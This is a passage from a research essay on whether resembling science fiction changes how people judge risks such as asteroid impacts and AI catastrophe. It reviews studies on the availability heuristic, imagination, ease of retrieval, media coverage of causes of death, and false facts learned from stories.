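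Fiction could strengthen two of these reasons. People may dismiss a risk they know from films as entertainment before considering any evidence. Someone who raises it in a meeting can also lose standing, because colleagues will associate her with killer robots. News coverage reinforces both effects. Editors want a striking contrast, so they pair staid Cambridge with the Terminator, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is very different. Other outlets copy the story, and readers, including other journalists, form their idea of the subject from the pictures.

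Fear of ridicule could keep people quiet without changing what they believe. An engineer might give a strange accident a 5% chance and leave it out of her report because she doesn't want to be laughed at. Her own estimate stays the same, but her colleagues lose a piece of evidence, and their estimates may end up too low. Something like this may happen in practice. A commenter on the Practical Ethics post who had taken part in risk analysis for large infrastructure projects recalled that teams quickly ignored the "silly" risks. The comment doesn't show whether team members thought those risks were impossible or merely embarrassing. People can also avoid choosing between belief and ridicule, as some interviewees do by placing film scenarios in the far future.

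### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

Astronomers who warned about asteroids hitting the Earth faced ridicule that they came to call the "giggle factor". Chapman (1998), who helped bring the danger to public attention, describes this ridicule in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*. The risk was unusual, but scientists could calculate how often impacts occur by counting craters on the Moon and using the ages of rocks from the Apollo missions. By Chapman's figures, an object more than a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, or a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. Known laws should clearly have overridden appearances in judging this risk.

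Many people laughed anyway. In Time, the journalist Leon Jaroff recalled that researchers who began looking for asteroids in the 1970s "were greeted in Congress by giggles". When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists made fun of him. George Brown, a congressman who supported a search for dangerous asteroids, opened a hearing in 1993 with remarks that Morrison, another astronomer who campaigned on the issue, later published. Brown conceded that members new to the subject tended to be skeptical, and added that no asteroid had ever killed any of their friends, relatives or constituents.

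Chapman partly blames the giggle factor for NASA's reluctance to act. In 1993 the agency sent Congress brief reports on the danger, but printed very few copies and issued no press releases. It had reportedly found $1.5 million to improve the search, but less than $500,000 remained by the time it handed out the money.

Chapman's history also shows how easily people can blame ridicule for decisions that had other causes. One senior NASA official saw the search for asteroids as competition for the basic research he preferred. The nuclear physicist Edward Teller wanted to practice deflecting asteroids with bombs, and after a closed meeting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1992, critics suspected that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. An earlier group of experts had drafted a report on the danger in 1981 but never released it. Chapman interviewed those involved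 and concluded that the chairman had taken on too much work and never finished the report, though some people assumed that NASA had found it too controversial.

Despite the laughter, there is little sign that the public's estimates of the risk were unreasonably low. In an early 1993 poll by the risk researcher Paul Slovic, only 25% of respondents had heard of the impact hazard. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about it and more wary of plans to act, particularly military ones. A politician could also have accepted the 1 in 1,000 figure and still put other problems first. Chapman himself thought several other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

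In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth. People now had a precedent for such a collision, and Chapman writes that the event turned an impact on Earth from a theoretical curiosity into a distinct possibility in the public mind.

Fiction seems to have helped as well. The proposed search, Spaceguard, took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in the summer of 1998, and Chapman thought they were beginning to make people take the hazard more seriously, although he found *Armageddon* preposterous in almost every respect. His impression counts against the idea that resemblance to a film always makes a danger easier to dismiss. But it is weak evidence about the films' own effect, because only months earlier astronomers had mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid might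 hit the Earth in 2028, and that scare led Congress to hold new hearings before either film opened.

By 2002 the search for large near-Earth asteroids was more than half complete, according to congressional testimony on SpaceRef (2002). Greater recognition did not bring much money, though. As late as 2009, NASA was spending less than $4 million a year on the search, The Space Review reports. The budget had grown to $40 million by 2014 because the government wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, not because it had come to recognize the threat. In 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, NASA took on planetary defense as a formal responsibility, as Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg note in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*.

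### The experiment that would isolate the effect

An experiment could separate the effect of resembling fiction from the other factors that changed in the asteroid case. Researchers would give two groups the same description of a risk and the same evidence, tell only one group that the risk sounds like science fiction, and ask both to estimate its probability. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

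The closest studies do not isolate the effect of resembling fiction. University of Zurich researchers ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but they differed from the others in subject as well as in how much they resembled fiction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has the same problem. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Respondents may have found extinction far-fetched, or they may have cared more about jobs and children, the two themes that did best.

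Researchers running the missing experiment would also need to report both the average and the spread of people's estimates. Asking participants separately whether they would mention the risk to a colleague would show whether the comparison with science fiction changes their beliefs or only what they are willing to say.

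## Experiments on imagining, remembering and estimating

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested the availability heuristic, the idea behind the inflation hypothesis. Few of their experiments involved fiction. Participants compared letter frequencies, imagined elections or estimated how many people die of diabetes, so applying the results to films requires an extra inference.

### The availability heuristic

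Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are easier to remember and imagine than rare ones. It misleads people when examples come to mind easily for reasons other than frequency, as they might after a memorable film.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test used the letters K, L, N, R and V, each of which is more common in English text as the third letter of a word than as the first. But it is easier to think of words by their first letter, so "kitchen" comes to mind sooner than "ask". They asked 152 people which position was more common for each letter. Of these, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and 47 chose the third. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. In other versions of the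 task, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

In 2016 Ebersole and colleagues repeated the task with about 2,900 people in Many Labs 3, a project that reran earlier psychology experiments. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists the effect as d = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.54. On average, answers favored the first position by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary).

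The error is therefore well established, but the task doesn't prove that ease of recall causes it. Tversky and Kahneman chose these letters because they are exceptions. In the word count they used, only eight consonants were more common in third place than in first. A person who had noticed that consonants often begin words would give the same wrong answers without trying to think of examples.

People make a similar error when they have to construct examples instead of remembering them. A group of ten people can form as many committees of two as committees of eight (45 of each), because every choice of two members leaves a different eight behind. Small committees are easier to picture, and participants generally gave lower estimates for larger ones. This task is a little closer to judging the risks of a new technology, since nobody can remember a disaster that hasn't happened, but the possible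 committees can be counted. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge one-time events in a similar way, for example by thinking of how a politician might lose an election, but their experiments covered only frequencies and probabilities that reduce to frequencies.

### Imagining an event

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this effect on one-time events. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some students to explain the victory as well made no difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

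In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked participants to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants then believed more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. In another of the 1982 experiments, some people imagined the benefits of cable television while others received an information packet about it. *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and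 Loftus, 2007) reports that those who had imagined the benefits were more likely to request a free week's trial and eventually to subscribe. Imagining can therefore affect behaviour as well as questionnaire answers, although wanting a service is different from thinking an event likely.

In a 1985 study, Sherman and colleagues examined what happens when an event is hard to imagine. Participants who imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture, such as a headache, thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made the disease seem less likely.

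This result predicts that people will overestimate some risks and underestimate others. A film makes some dangers easy to picture, which should raise viewers' estimates of them. Other dangers remain hard to picture, and a person who tries to imagine one and fails may lower her estimate. Someone who has seen *Jurassic Park* can easily imagine an engineered animal breaking through a fence, but she may struggle to imagine an altered gene spreading slowly through wild grasses, and so judge it less likely than the evidence warrants. Bostrom's good-story bias leads to the same prediction, and the difficulty of imagining some dangers is one possible explanation for that bias.

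Hawking and his co-authors feared that people would dismiss a danger because films had shown it. Ease of imagining cannot explain this effect, because films make a danger easier to picture and so should raise estimates of its probability. If people lower their estimates instead, some other process must outweigh the ease of imagining, such as thinking of the danger as fiction.

Films also differ from these experiments because viewers see images that someone else has made, and the events usually happen to someone else. Thomas and colleagues varied both features in a study of people who regularly drank caffeinated soft drinks. Participants either imagined a scenario or only read one, and the scenario was either personally relevant or not. They reported how many soft drinks they had each week, both before the task and some weeks after it.

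| Task | Drinks a week, first report | Drinks a week, second report | First report as participants later remembered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a personally relevant scenario | 11.1 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Read a personally relevant scenario | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Imagined a less relevant scenario | 11.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Read a less relevant scenario | 11.2 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

Personal relevance made a larger difference than imagining did, which suggests that a film about distant strangers might have less influence than the earlier experiments imply. However, the last column shows that people who had imagined a personally relevant scenario remembered their first answer as less than half of what it had been, while those who had read one remembered it almost exactly. These answers were reports of behavior, not probability estimates. But if probability estimates behave the same way, a person could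 change her estimate of a danger after picturing it vividly and believe she had held the new estimate all along.

### Imagining the same event again

People often come across a famous film's scenes many times, in repeat viewings, jokes and news illustrations. Szpunar and Schacter's *Get Real* (2013) tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, which the researchers combined at random into prompts, such as a particular friend, a baseball stadium and a phone. The students spent 12.5 seconds imagining a positive, negative or neutral future event for each prompt. The next day they imagined half the events four times and the other half once, then rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

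The positive and negative events seemed more plausible after four repetitions, while the change for neutral events was too small to distinguish from chance. Emotional events started out less plausible than neutral ones and caught up with them. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (Szpunar, Jing and colleagues, 2015) used nearly the same procedure with 22 people in a brain scanner and found that neutral events gained as much plausibility as emotional ones. Because the results differ, it is unclear whether frightening films are especially likely to inflate estimates.

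Repetition had the opposite effect when people imagined changes to their own past. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, asked students to recall real events and imagine them turning out differently. One student remembered missing a film because a credit card had failed, and imagined the card working. After four repetitions, the 30 students included in the analysis found these alternatives easier to imagine and more detailed, but less plausible.

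| Imagined event | Plausibility after one repetition | After four | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future, negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | Szpunar and Schacter |
| Future, positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | Szpunar and Schacter |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | Szpunar and Schacter |
| Future, negative | 2.39 | 2.67 | Szpunar and colleagues |
| Future, positive | 2.72 | 3.04 | Szpunar and colleagues |
| Future, neutral | 2.69 | 3.08 | Szpunar and colleagues |
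| Past, changed for the better | 2.89 | 2.59 | De Brigard and colleagues |
| Past, changed for the worse | 3.02 | 2.86 | De Brigard and colleagues |
| Past, changed neutrally | 3.93 | 3.86 | De Brigard and colleagues |

An event can therefore become easier to imagine without becoming more believable. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that each repetition draws attention to how the imagined version differs from what really happened. A future event has no true version to compare with. If they are right, the effect of seeing a film again may depend on what the viewer knows. A geneticist who rewatches *Jurassic Park* can compare it with real laboratories and may find it less convincing each time, while someone who knows no genetics cannot make that comparison. No one in these studies watched a film, so this is a guess.

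The ratings also measure plausibility rather than how likely participants thought the events were. Szpunar and Schacter chose plausibility because participants might have given almost all of these invented events the lowest rating for likelihood. A rise from 2.27 to 2.77 on a five-point scale can't be converted into percentage points of probability. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, also distinguish plausibility from probability, and warn that familiar futures can gain too much influence within institutions even when the evidence for them is uncertain.

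In a more recent experiment that did measure perceived likelihood, imagining success at personal goals did not make it seem more likely. For *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had 187 students list their most important personal goals. One group then imagined achieving each of nine goals three times, for 15 seconds each time, while a comparison group searched arrays of letters. The researchers cite other recent studies, however, in which repeated imagining did raise the perceived likelihood of future events. The students had probably thought about their goals many times before, so a few more seconds may have added little. Similarly, one more robot film may have little effect on someone who has already seen dozens.

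### What people remember and how easily they remember it

Availability could affect judgment through what people recall. If most of the intelligent machines a person can think of are murderous, she may conclude that intelligent machines tend to be dangerous. Availability could also work through how easy recall feels. If she notices that a murderous machine came to mind at once, she may infer that such machines are common.

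In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Schwarz, Bless and colleagues point out that the classic experiments don't show whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman read out a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and listeners said it contained more men. The famous names were easier to recall, but listeners also recalled about 50% more of them than of the less famous ones, so either could explain the judgment.

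Schwarz and colleagues designed an experiment in which what people recalled and how easily they recalled it would support opposite conclusions. They asked 40 female students at a German university to describe occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Some gave six examples and others twelve. Twelve examples provide more evidence than six, but they are harder to think of. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a scale from 1 to 10.

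| Examples recalled | Self-rating after six | Self-rating after twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive behavior | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Unassertive behavior | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who recalled twelve assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive. A pattern this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% limit, but a second experiment with 158 students produced a clearer result. In a third, the effect disappeared when participants could attribute the difficulty to something else, such as background music.

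The two explanations make different predictions about technology risks. Suppose a researcher asks people to list ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Most could quickly name two from films. If content matters, people asked for twelve should worry more and give a higher probability than people asked for two, because they have thought of more routes to disaster. If felt ease matters, they should give a lower probability, because they struggled to reach twelve.

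For many years, the evidence for felt ease looked strong. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect. Participants' reports of how easy the task felt accounted for between a third and a half of it, so other processes must also contribute. For instance, people asked to list many examples may also think of more counterexamples. The researchers estimated that publication bias, the tendency to publish successful experiments rather than failed ones, might account for up to a third of the effect.

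Large replications of the original experiment have failed. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no effect on self-ratings. They also ran three eyewitness studies, with 343, 350 and 312 participants, and found no effect on how confident the witnesses were. In three of the four studies, participants noticed the intended difference in difficulty, but it didn't change their judgments. In 2019, Yeager and colleagues had found no significant effect among 1,325 people.

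Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* attributes the contrast to publication bias and puts the true effect close to zero. It argues that the meta-analysis gave tiny studies too much weight. Seven results from samples of fewer than ten people, six of them from a single dissertation, strongly influenced the estimate. When the critic weighted the results by sample size and corrected for bias, the effect almost vanished. The critic also collected 128 published tests, of which 83% were statistically significant, and estimated that only 8% would be significant if every test ever run had been available.

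These corrections depend partly on the assumption that small studies report larger effects because of bias, but those studies might have used different methods that really do produce larger effects. The two large replications don't depend on such assumptions, and together they make it doubtful that recalling twelve examples changes how assertive people think they are.

These findings are weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects. People have known their own personalities for years, so a few minutes of difficulty with recall may not change their minds. Replication Index concedes that the effect may be real in a few other cases, such as a set of studies in which people judged a shop to be cheaper after recalling a few low-priced products than after recalling many. It suggests that they had little other information to rely on, which is also true of most people who judge the risks of a new technology.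 The feeling of ease may therefore inflate their probability judgments, but there is little reliable evidence for this so far. The dispute doesn't affect the simpler idea that people rely on the content of what they remember.

### Causes of death in the news

If people rely on what they remember, news and entertainment could distort their estimates by supplying unrepresentative examples. The most famous evidence is a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which asked Americans to estimate annual US deaths from each of 41 causes. Compared with the general trend across all the causes, participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated quieter ones such as diabetes, stroke and asthma.

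Newspaper coverage seemed to explain the pattern. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper the researchers analyzed reported homicide 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Textbooks and popular books have repeated this explanation ever since. Kahneman wrote that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage".

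In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) noticed that Lichtenstein and colleagues had never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. He screened 816 articles for similar studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage, and found two, one from Germany by Hertwig and colleagues (2005) and one from Switzerland by Pachur and colleagues (2012).

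Pachur asked 250 people to rate how dramatic each cause of death was. For each country, he then ranked the causes by actual deaths, media coverage and the number of deaths participants attributed to them. Compared with their rank in actual deaths, dramatic causes should rank higher in coverage if the media exaggerate them, and higher in participants' estimates if people do too. He used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit the hypotheses that drama makes a difference and that it doesn't.

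| Study | Participants who estimated deaths | Do the media overrepresent dramatic causes? | Do people overestimate dramatic causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 28,000 to 1 for | 6 to 1 for |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 62 to 1 for | 7 to 1 against |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 20,000 to 1 for | 15 to 1 against |
| All three | 204 | 211,000 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |

The media exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the original American participants did the same. The Swiss result bears most directly on fiction because the researchers measured media coverage by asking participants how many cases of each cause they could recall from news and entertainment, including films and novels. Dramatic deaths were heavily overrepresented among the cases they recalled, but their estimates showed no matching distortion. Participants seem to have set aside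 many of the examples they remembered. This counts against the idea that people automatically treat events in films as past cases, although the measure doesn't separate fiction from news.

People's estimates were more closely related to cases among their family, friends and acquaintances than to media coverage. Across the three studies, the evidence favored a link between more cases in participants' social circles and higher estimates by about 120 to 1, and it weighed against a similar link with media coverage by about 6 to 1. Relying on the social circle was also sensible, because the cases people knew of personally tracked the true death rates somewhat better than coverage did.

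Because Pachur compared ranks, he would not detect an exaggeration that left the order of the causes unchanged. He also checked eight further datasets that contained estimates but no measure of coverage. Across all 11 datasets, the evidence still leaned against a distortion but was inconclusive, and one of his two analyses found a slight tendency to overestimate more dramatic causes. A small effect may therefore exist. But in the three main studies, drama affected people's estimates only about a fifth as much as it affected media coverage, which is far from the textbook account that people's estimates mirror the news.

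The findings also concern estimates of frequency and not worry. Pachur accepts that coverage may influence how concerned people are about a danger.

### When nobody knows a victim

Almost everyone knows someone who has had cancer or a car accident, but nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. The studies Pachur analyzed covered only established causes of death, so we can only infer how people judge risks like these.

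Some people may treat the lack of cases as a sign of safety. George Brown appealed to this intuition when he reminded fellow members of Congress that no asteroid had killed anyone they knew. But not knowing a victim is weak evidence of safety, even when the danger already exists. Suppose a disease kills either 1 in 1,000 people or 1 in 10,000, and a person knows 150 people. The chance that none of them has died of it is about 86% at the higher rate and 98.5% at the lower. Knowing no victim therefore favors the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14 (0.985 ÷ 0.86).

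Nobody can know a victim of a technology that doesn't exist yet, however dangerous it will turn out to be, so the likelihood ratio for not knowing one is 1. A person who is reassured by not knowing a victim would lower her estimate of the risk without any evidence, just as someone alarmed by a thriller would raise hers.

The participants in Pachur's studies could ignore dramatic stories because they had better examples from their own lives. People without such examples might rely on fictional ones from films instead. If so, fiction should distort estimates of new dangers more than estimates of familiar ones, and Pachur's findings would not rule out that it inflates estimates of the risks from emerging technology.

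People may also judge a new danger by real experiences that resemble it. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, surveyed 4,525 Americans in 2020 about how many people with COVID would die of it. The average estimate was 8.6% and the median was 3.3%, while scientists at the time put the figure at about 0.68%. Respondents who had recently been in the hospital for some other reason gave an average of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else.

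People aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of dying if infected with COVID at 8% on average, although it was about 0.01%. People over 69 put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues think that experiences similar to a new danger help people imagine it, while dissimilar ones interfere. Older people remember surviving many other kinds of trouble, and those memories may make it harder for them to picture dying of COVID.

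Differences between groups in a survey could have other causes, so in 2023 the researchers ran an experiment with 3,000 people. They asked some participants to recall a case of identity theft they had suffered, a period of financial difficulty or the death of a loved one from illness. Everyone then estimated the chance that a major cyberattack would seriously affect them within five years. Among people who had experienced identity theft, recalling it raised estimates by 0.22 standard deviations. Recalling a loved one's death had no clear effect overall, but it raised estimates by the same amount among participants who saw that loss as relatively similar to a cyberattack. The effect was close to zero among those who saw less similarity.

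Victims of identity theft may learn something about how well companies protect their computers. But a relative's death from illness is not evidence about cyberattacks, so the increase it caused in estimates of their likelihood was inflation. A film scene might work the same way if the viewer thinks it resembles the danger she is judging, but Bordalo and colleagues asked only about events in people's lives.

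Their theory also suggests how a film could lower someone's estimate of a risk. Recalling one memory makes others harder to retrieve, including ones that would have helped the person imagine the danger. Someone asked about AI-assisted attacks on the power grid might immediately think of *Terminator*, decide that a robot army has little to do with power stations, and never remember the week when hackers shut down her local hospital.

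## Experiments on what people learn from invented stories

In most experiments on availability, participants imagined or remembered events. Other psychologists have given people fiction and measured what they believed afterwards. Their results bear more directly on Yudkowsky's claim that people treat stories as evidence, although the stories were mostly about ordinary life, not new technology.

### False facts planted in stories

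Novels mention real cities, wars and diseases, and readers can learn about the world from these passages. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, tested what happens when the passages are wrong. Participants read several short stories, worked on an unrelated visual puzzle, and then took a general knowledge test. As Houts (2021) explains in *Facts from Fiction*, each fact could appear in a correct, false or neutral version. For example, a character might mention crossing the largest ocean in the world and call it the Pacific, call it the Atlantic, or leave it unnamed.

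The neutral version shows how often people make a mistake that the story didn't prompt. Compared with it, the false version made participants more likely to give the planted wrong answer and less likely to give the right one. This happened with both well-known and obscure facts, and rereading the stories strengthened the effect.

Other researchers later reused two of the stories with 72 undergraduates and told them to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer. The students still repeated more than a third of the false facts.

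| Version in the story | Correct answers | Planted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| Neutral | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| False | 21.2% | 36.5% |

One false sentence in a story made the wrong answer about eight times as common, while one correct sentence raised the share of correct answers by about 21 percentage points. Readers who ignored every fact in a novel would therefore avoid such errors but also learn less.

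Participants in the original experiments knew they were using information from the stories, but reading a story still made them more likely to believe they had known that information before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely give unless they have read them in the story. Like the soft drink consumers who misremembered their earlier reports, they had forgotten what they used to think. A person who wants to discount what she learned from a novel may therefore be unable to tell which of her beliefs came from it.

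Knowing the right answer doesn't protect readers much either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio, Barber and colleagues, 2013), participants answered general knowledge questions before they read the stories. On a later test, they repeated errors from the stories on questions they had first answered correctly, including some they had answered with the highest confidence. The effect was equally large whether or not they had known the fact beforehand.

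*Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) describes how memory could produce these errors. Someone who reads that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky forms a new association between the city and the state's capital. If she doesn't think of Frankfort, the real capital, while reading, Louisville may come to mind first when someone later asks her for the capital, even if she never decided that the story was right.

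### Warnings and corrections

In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that stories contained errors, but the warning did not reduce the students' reliance on them. Following the plot may have left students too little attention for checking facts, so in another experiment Marsh and Fazio warned everyone and made some of the stories easier, at a reading level suitable for 12-year-olds. The easier stories did not reduce students' reliance either.

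Marsh and Fazio then asked participants to press a key whenever they noticed an error. This reduced the number of errors they repeated, but according to Dreyer's (2013) summary on the blog OnFiction, they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. Readers seem able to check a story as they go, but they don't do so unless something keeps reminding them.

Some attempts to help people notice errors in stories backfired. When Fazio and Marsh presented the stories more slowly to give people more time, people repeated more of the errors. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, printed some of the phrases that needed checking in red, so that readers could judge whether they were correct without having to search for them. Readers became more likely to repeat the highlighted errors, even ones that contradicted well-known facts. The red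 type probably made the phrases more memorable without getting readers to evaluate them.

Rapp and colleagues had more success when they asked participants to correct the errors, which requires recalling the right answer. They also used claims that were more practically important than the names of oceans and capitals, such as "mental illness is contagious" and "seat belts do not save lives". In their first experiment, 28 students read a 19-page kidnapping story in which the characters discussed 16 such topics, half of them accurately. The students then judged whether statements were true in everyday life. They made twice as many mistakes on topics the characters had got wrong as on topics the characters had got right, although on average about 92% of a separate group of students had picked the correct version of each claim. In later experiments, participants who corrected the story as they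 read made far fewer mistakes.

This remedy is least useful for emerging technology. Most people know that seat belts save lives and can correct a character who denies it. But a reader of a thriller about an engineered virus usually doesn't know how fast such a virus could mutate, so she has nothing to replace the author's version with.

### Implausible errors and fantastic settings

Readers reject some of what they read. Houts describes experiments by Hinze and colleagues in which participants readily repeated plausible errors but were much less likely to repeat implausible ones. In Houts's own stories, a plausible error was that Saturn is the largest planet, and an implausible one was that Pluto is.

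In experiments that Rapp and other colleagues published in 2014, readers repeated fewer errors from stories with fantastic settings than from realistic ones. The researchers suggested that an unrealistic setting helps readers remember where information came from. If so, a film about a robot war in the distant future may teach its audience fewer false facts than a thriller set in a present-day laboratory. That would limit how much the film inflates probability judgments, but would not by itself deflate them.

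An unreliable narrator only partly protects readers from picking up false facts. In an experiment with 72 undergraduates, some narrators boasted of an excellent memory and others admitted to a poor one. Students repeated 41% of the false facts from reliable narrators and 32% of those from unreliable ones. Even the 32% rate is about seven times the 4.6% for neutral versions.

Houts tried to make readers suspicious in a different way. Some stories contained two blatant errors, such as the Pilgrims sailing to America on the *Titanic*, before a final statement that could be true or false. The clearest effect was that readers learned true final statements less well after the errors, although Houts had expected the errors to make readers warier of false ones. Similarly, a viewer who finds a film ridiculous might ignore an accurate detail in it. If that detail were a reason for concern, her estimate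 of the danger would stay too low.

### How a false fact could change a probability estimate

The experiments on planted facts don't confirm Yudkowsky's suggestion that people use whole plots as historical cases. Participants were not asked how likely a future event was, and the planted facts were background details, such as the size of the Atlantic. Readers have some reason to trust such details because authors often get them right, but they know that the plot is invented. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory, partly by remembering where information came from and partly by reasoning about its content, but that some information from stories still enters their beliefs about the world. Someone could therefore pick up a detail about laboratory equipment from a thriller without coming to believe that the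 outbreak in the story happened.

These experiments suggest another way fiction can distort an estimate. Suppose a character in a thriller remarks that laboratories have a serious virus leak about once a year, when the true average is once every ten years. A viewer dismisses the plot but remembers the figure, and later believes she has always known it. She then estimates the chance of at least one leak in the next year. If leaks happen at random, the correct answer is about 10%, but her figure gives about 63%. Her estimate is far too high, even though she reasons correctly from the figure and doesn't treat the film as a precedent.

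A reassuring detail would have the opposite effect. If the character had said that leaks happen once a century, the same calculation would give about 1%. Whether a film raises or lowers estimates could therefore depend as much on incidental claims about how a technology works as on how frightening the plot is. The experiments did not measure this, so it remains a conjecture.

### Absorption in a story

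In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories change people's beliefs by absorbing them, so that their attention and feelings are focused on the story's events. They called this absorption narrative transportation and developed a questionnaire to measure it.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain the reasoning behind this idea. When a leaflet tells a smoker to quit, he notices the attempt to persuade him and thinks of objections. If he is absorbed in a film about a smoker, he may not notice one. He also has less attention to spare for objections and may not want to spoil his enjoyment by looking for them. A viewer caught up in an escape from an infected city is similarly unlikely to stop and ask whether a virus could spread that fast.

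Oschatz and Marker tested the idea by combining studies that compared stories with non-narrative messages, such as brochures. People found the stories more absorbing, and those who were more absorbed moved slightly further towards the view being promoted. But absorption accounted for only about 0.01 of the stories' advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, and it had no detectable influence at follow-up. Only a handful of studies had measured absorption, so its true contribution could be larger.

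Absorption in a story could even reduce what people learn from its incidental details. An engrossed reader may be less likely to notice an error, but may also pay less attention to the sentence that contains it. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2014), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, found that people picked up more false facts from a plain list than from an engaging story. Absorption may therefore matter more for a story's main message than for facts its characters mention in passing.

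### Does the influence of fiction grow with time?

The kidnapping story that Rapp and colleagues used came from a 1997 experiment by Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis. Students who read unsupported claims in fiction, including that mental illness is contagious, became more inclined to accept them. They were more easily persuaded by a story set at another university than by one set at their own, which suggested that people examine a story more carefully when they know the place it describes.

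Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment in 1999. The story again changed students' beliefs, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar settings did not reappear. The evidence that fiction can change beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that a familiar setting protects readers.

In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported that a fictional story influenced people's beliefs more two weeks after they read it than immediately afterwards. One possible reason is that people forget the source of a claim sooner than the claim. Someone who at first dismisses a film's claims as fiction might therefore find them more convincing two weeks later.

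Later research gives little sign that this usually happens. Oschatz and Marker combined 14 studies that tested people both immediately and up to 180 days later. Stories had an advantage over other messages of 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison can't show whether the stories' influence lasted, because both kinds of message could have lost influence at the same rate. Among the later tests, the advantage was about 0.002 standard deviations smaller for each additional day of delay. Oschatz and Marker describe this decline as close to zero, but over two months it would add up to 0.12, most of the original advantage.

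Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*. They note that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them both soon after a film or broadcast and again later, although some lasted for more than a year. Appel and Richter may have found a real increase for their particular story, but that doesn't justify assuming that a film's influence grows after people have seen it.

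### How much stories change beliefs

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average effect. Some meta-analyses of stories and persuasion find a clear effect on beliefs and others find almost none. Much of this difference comes from what researchers compared the stories with.

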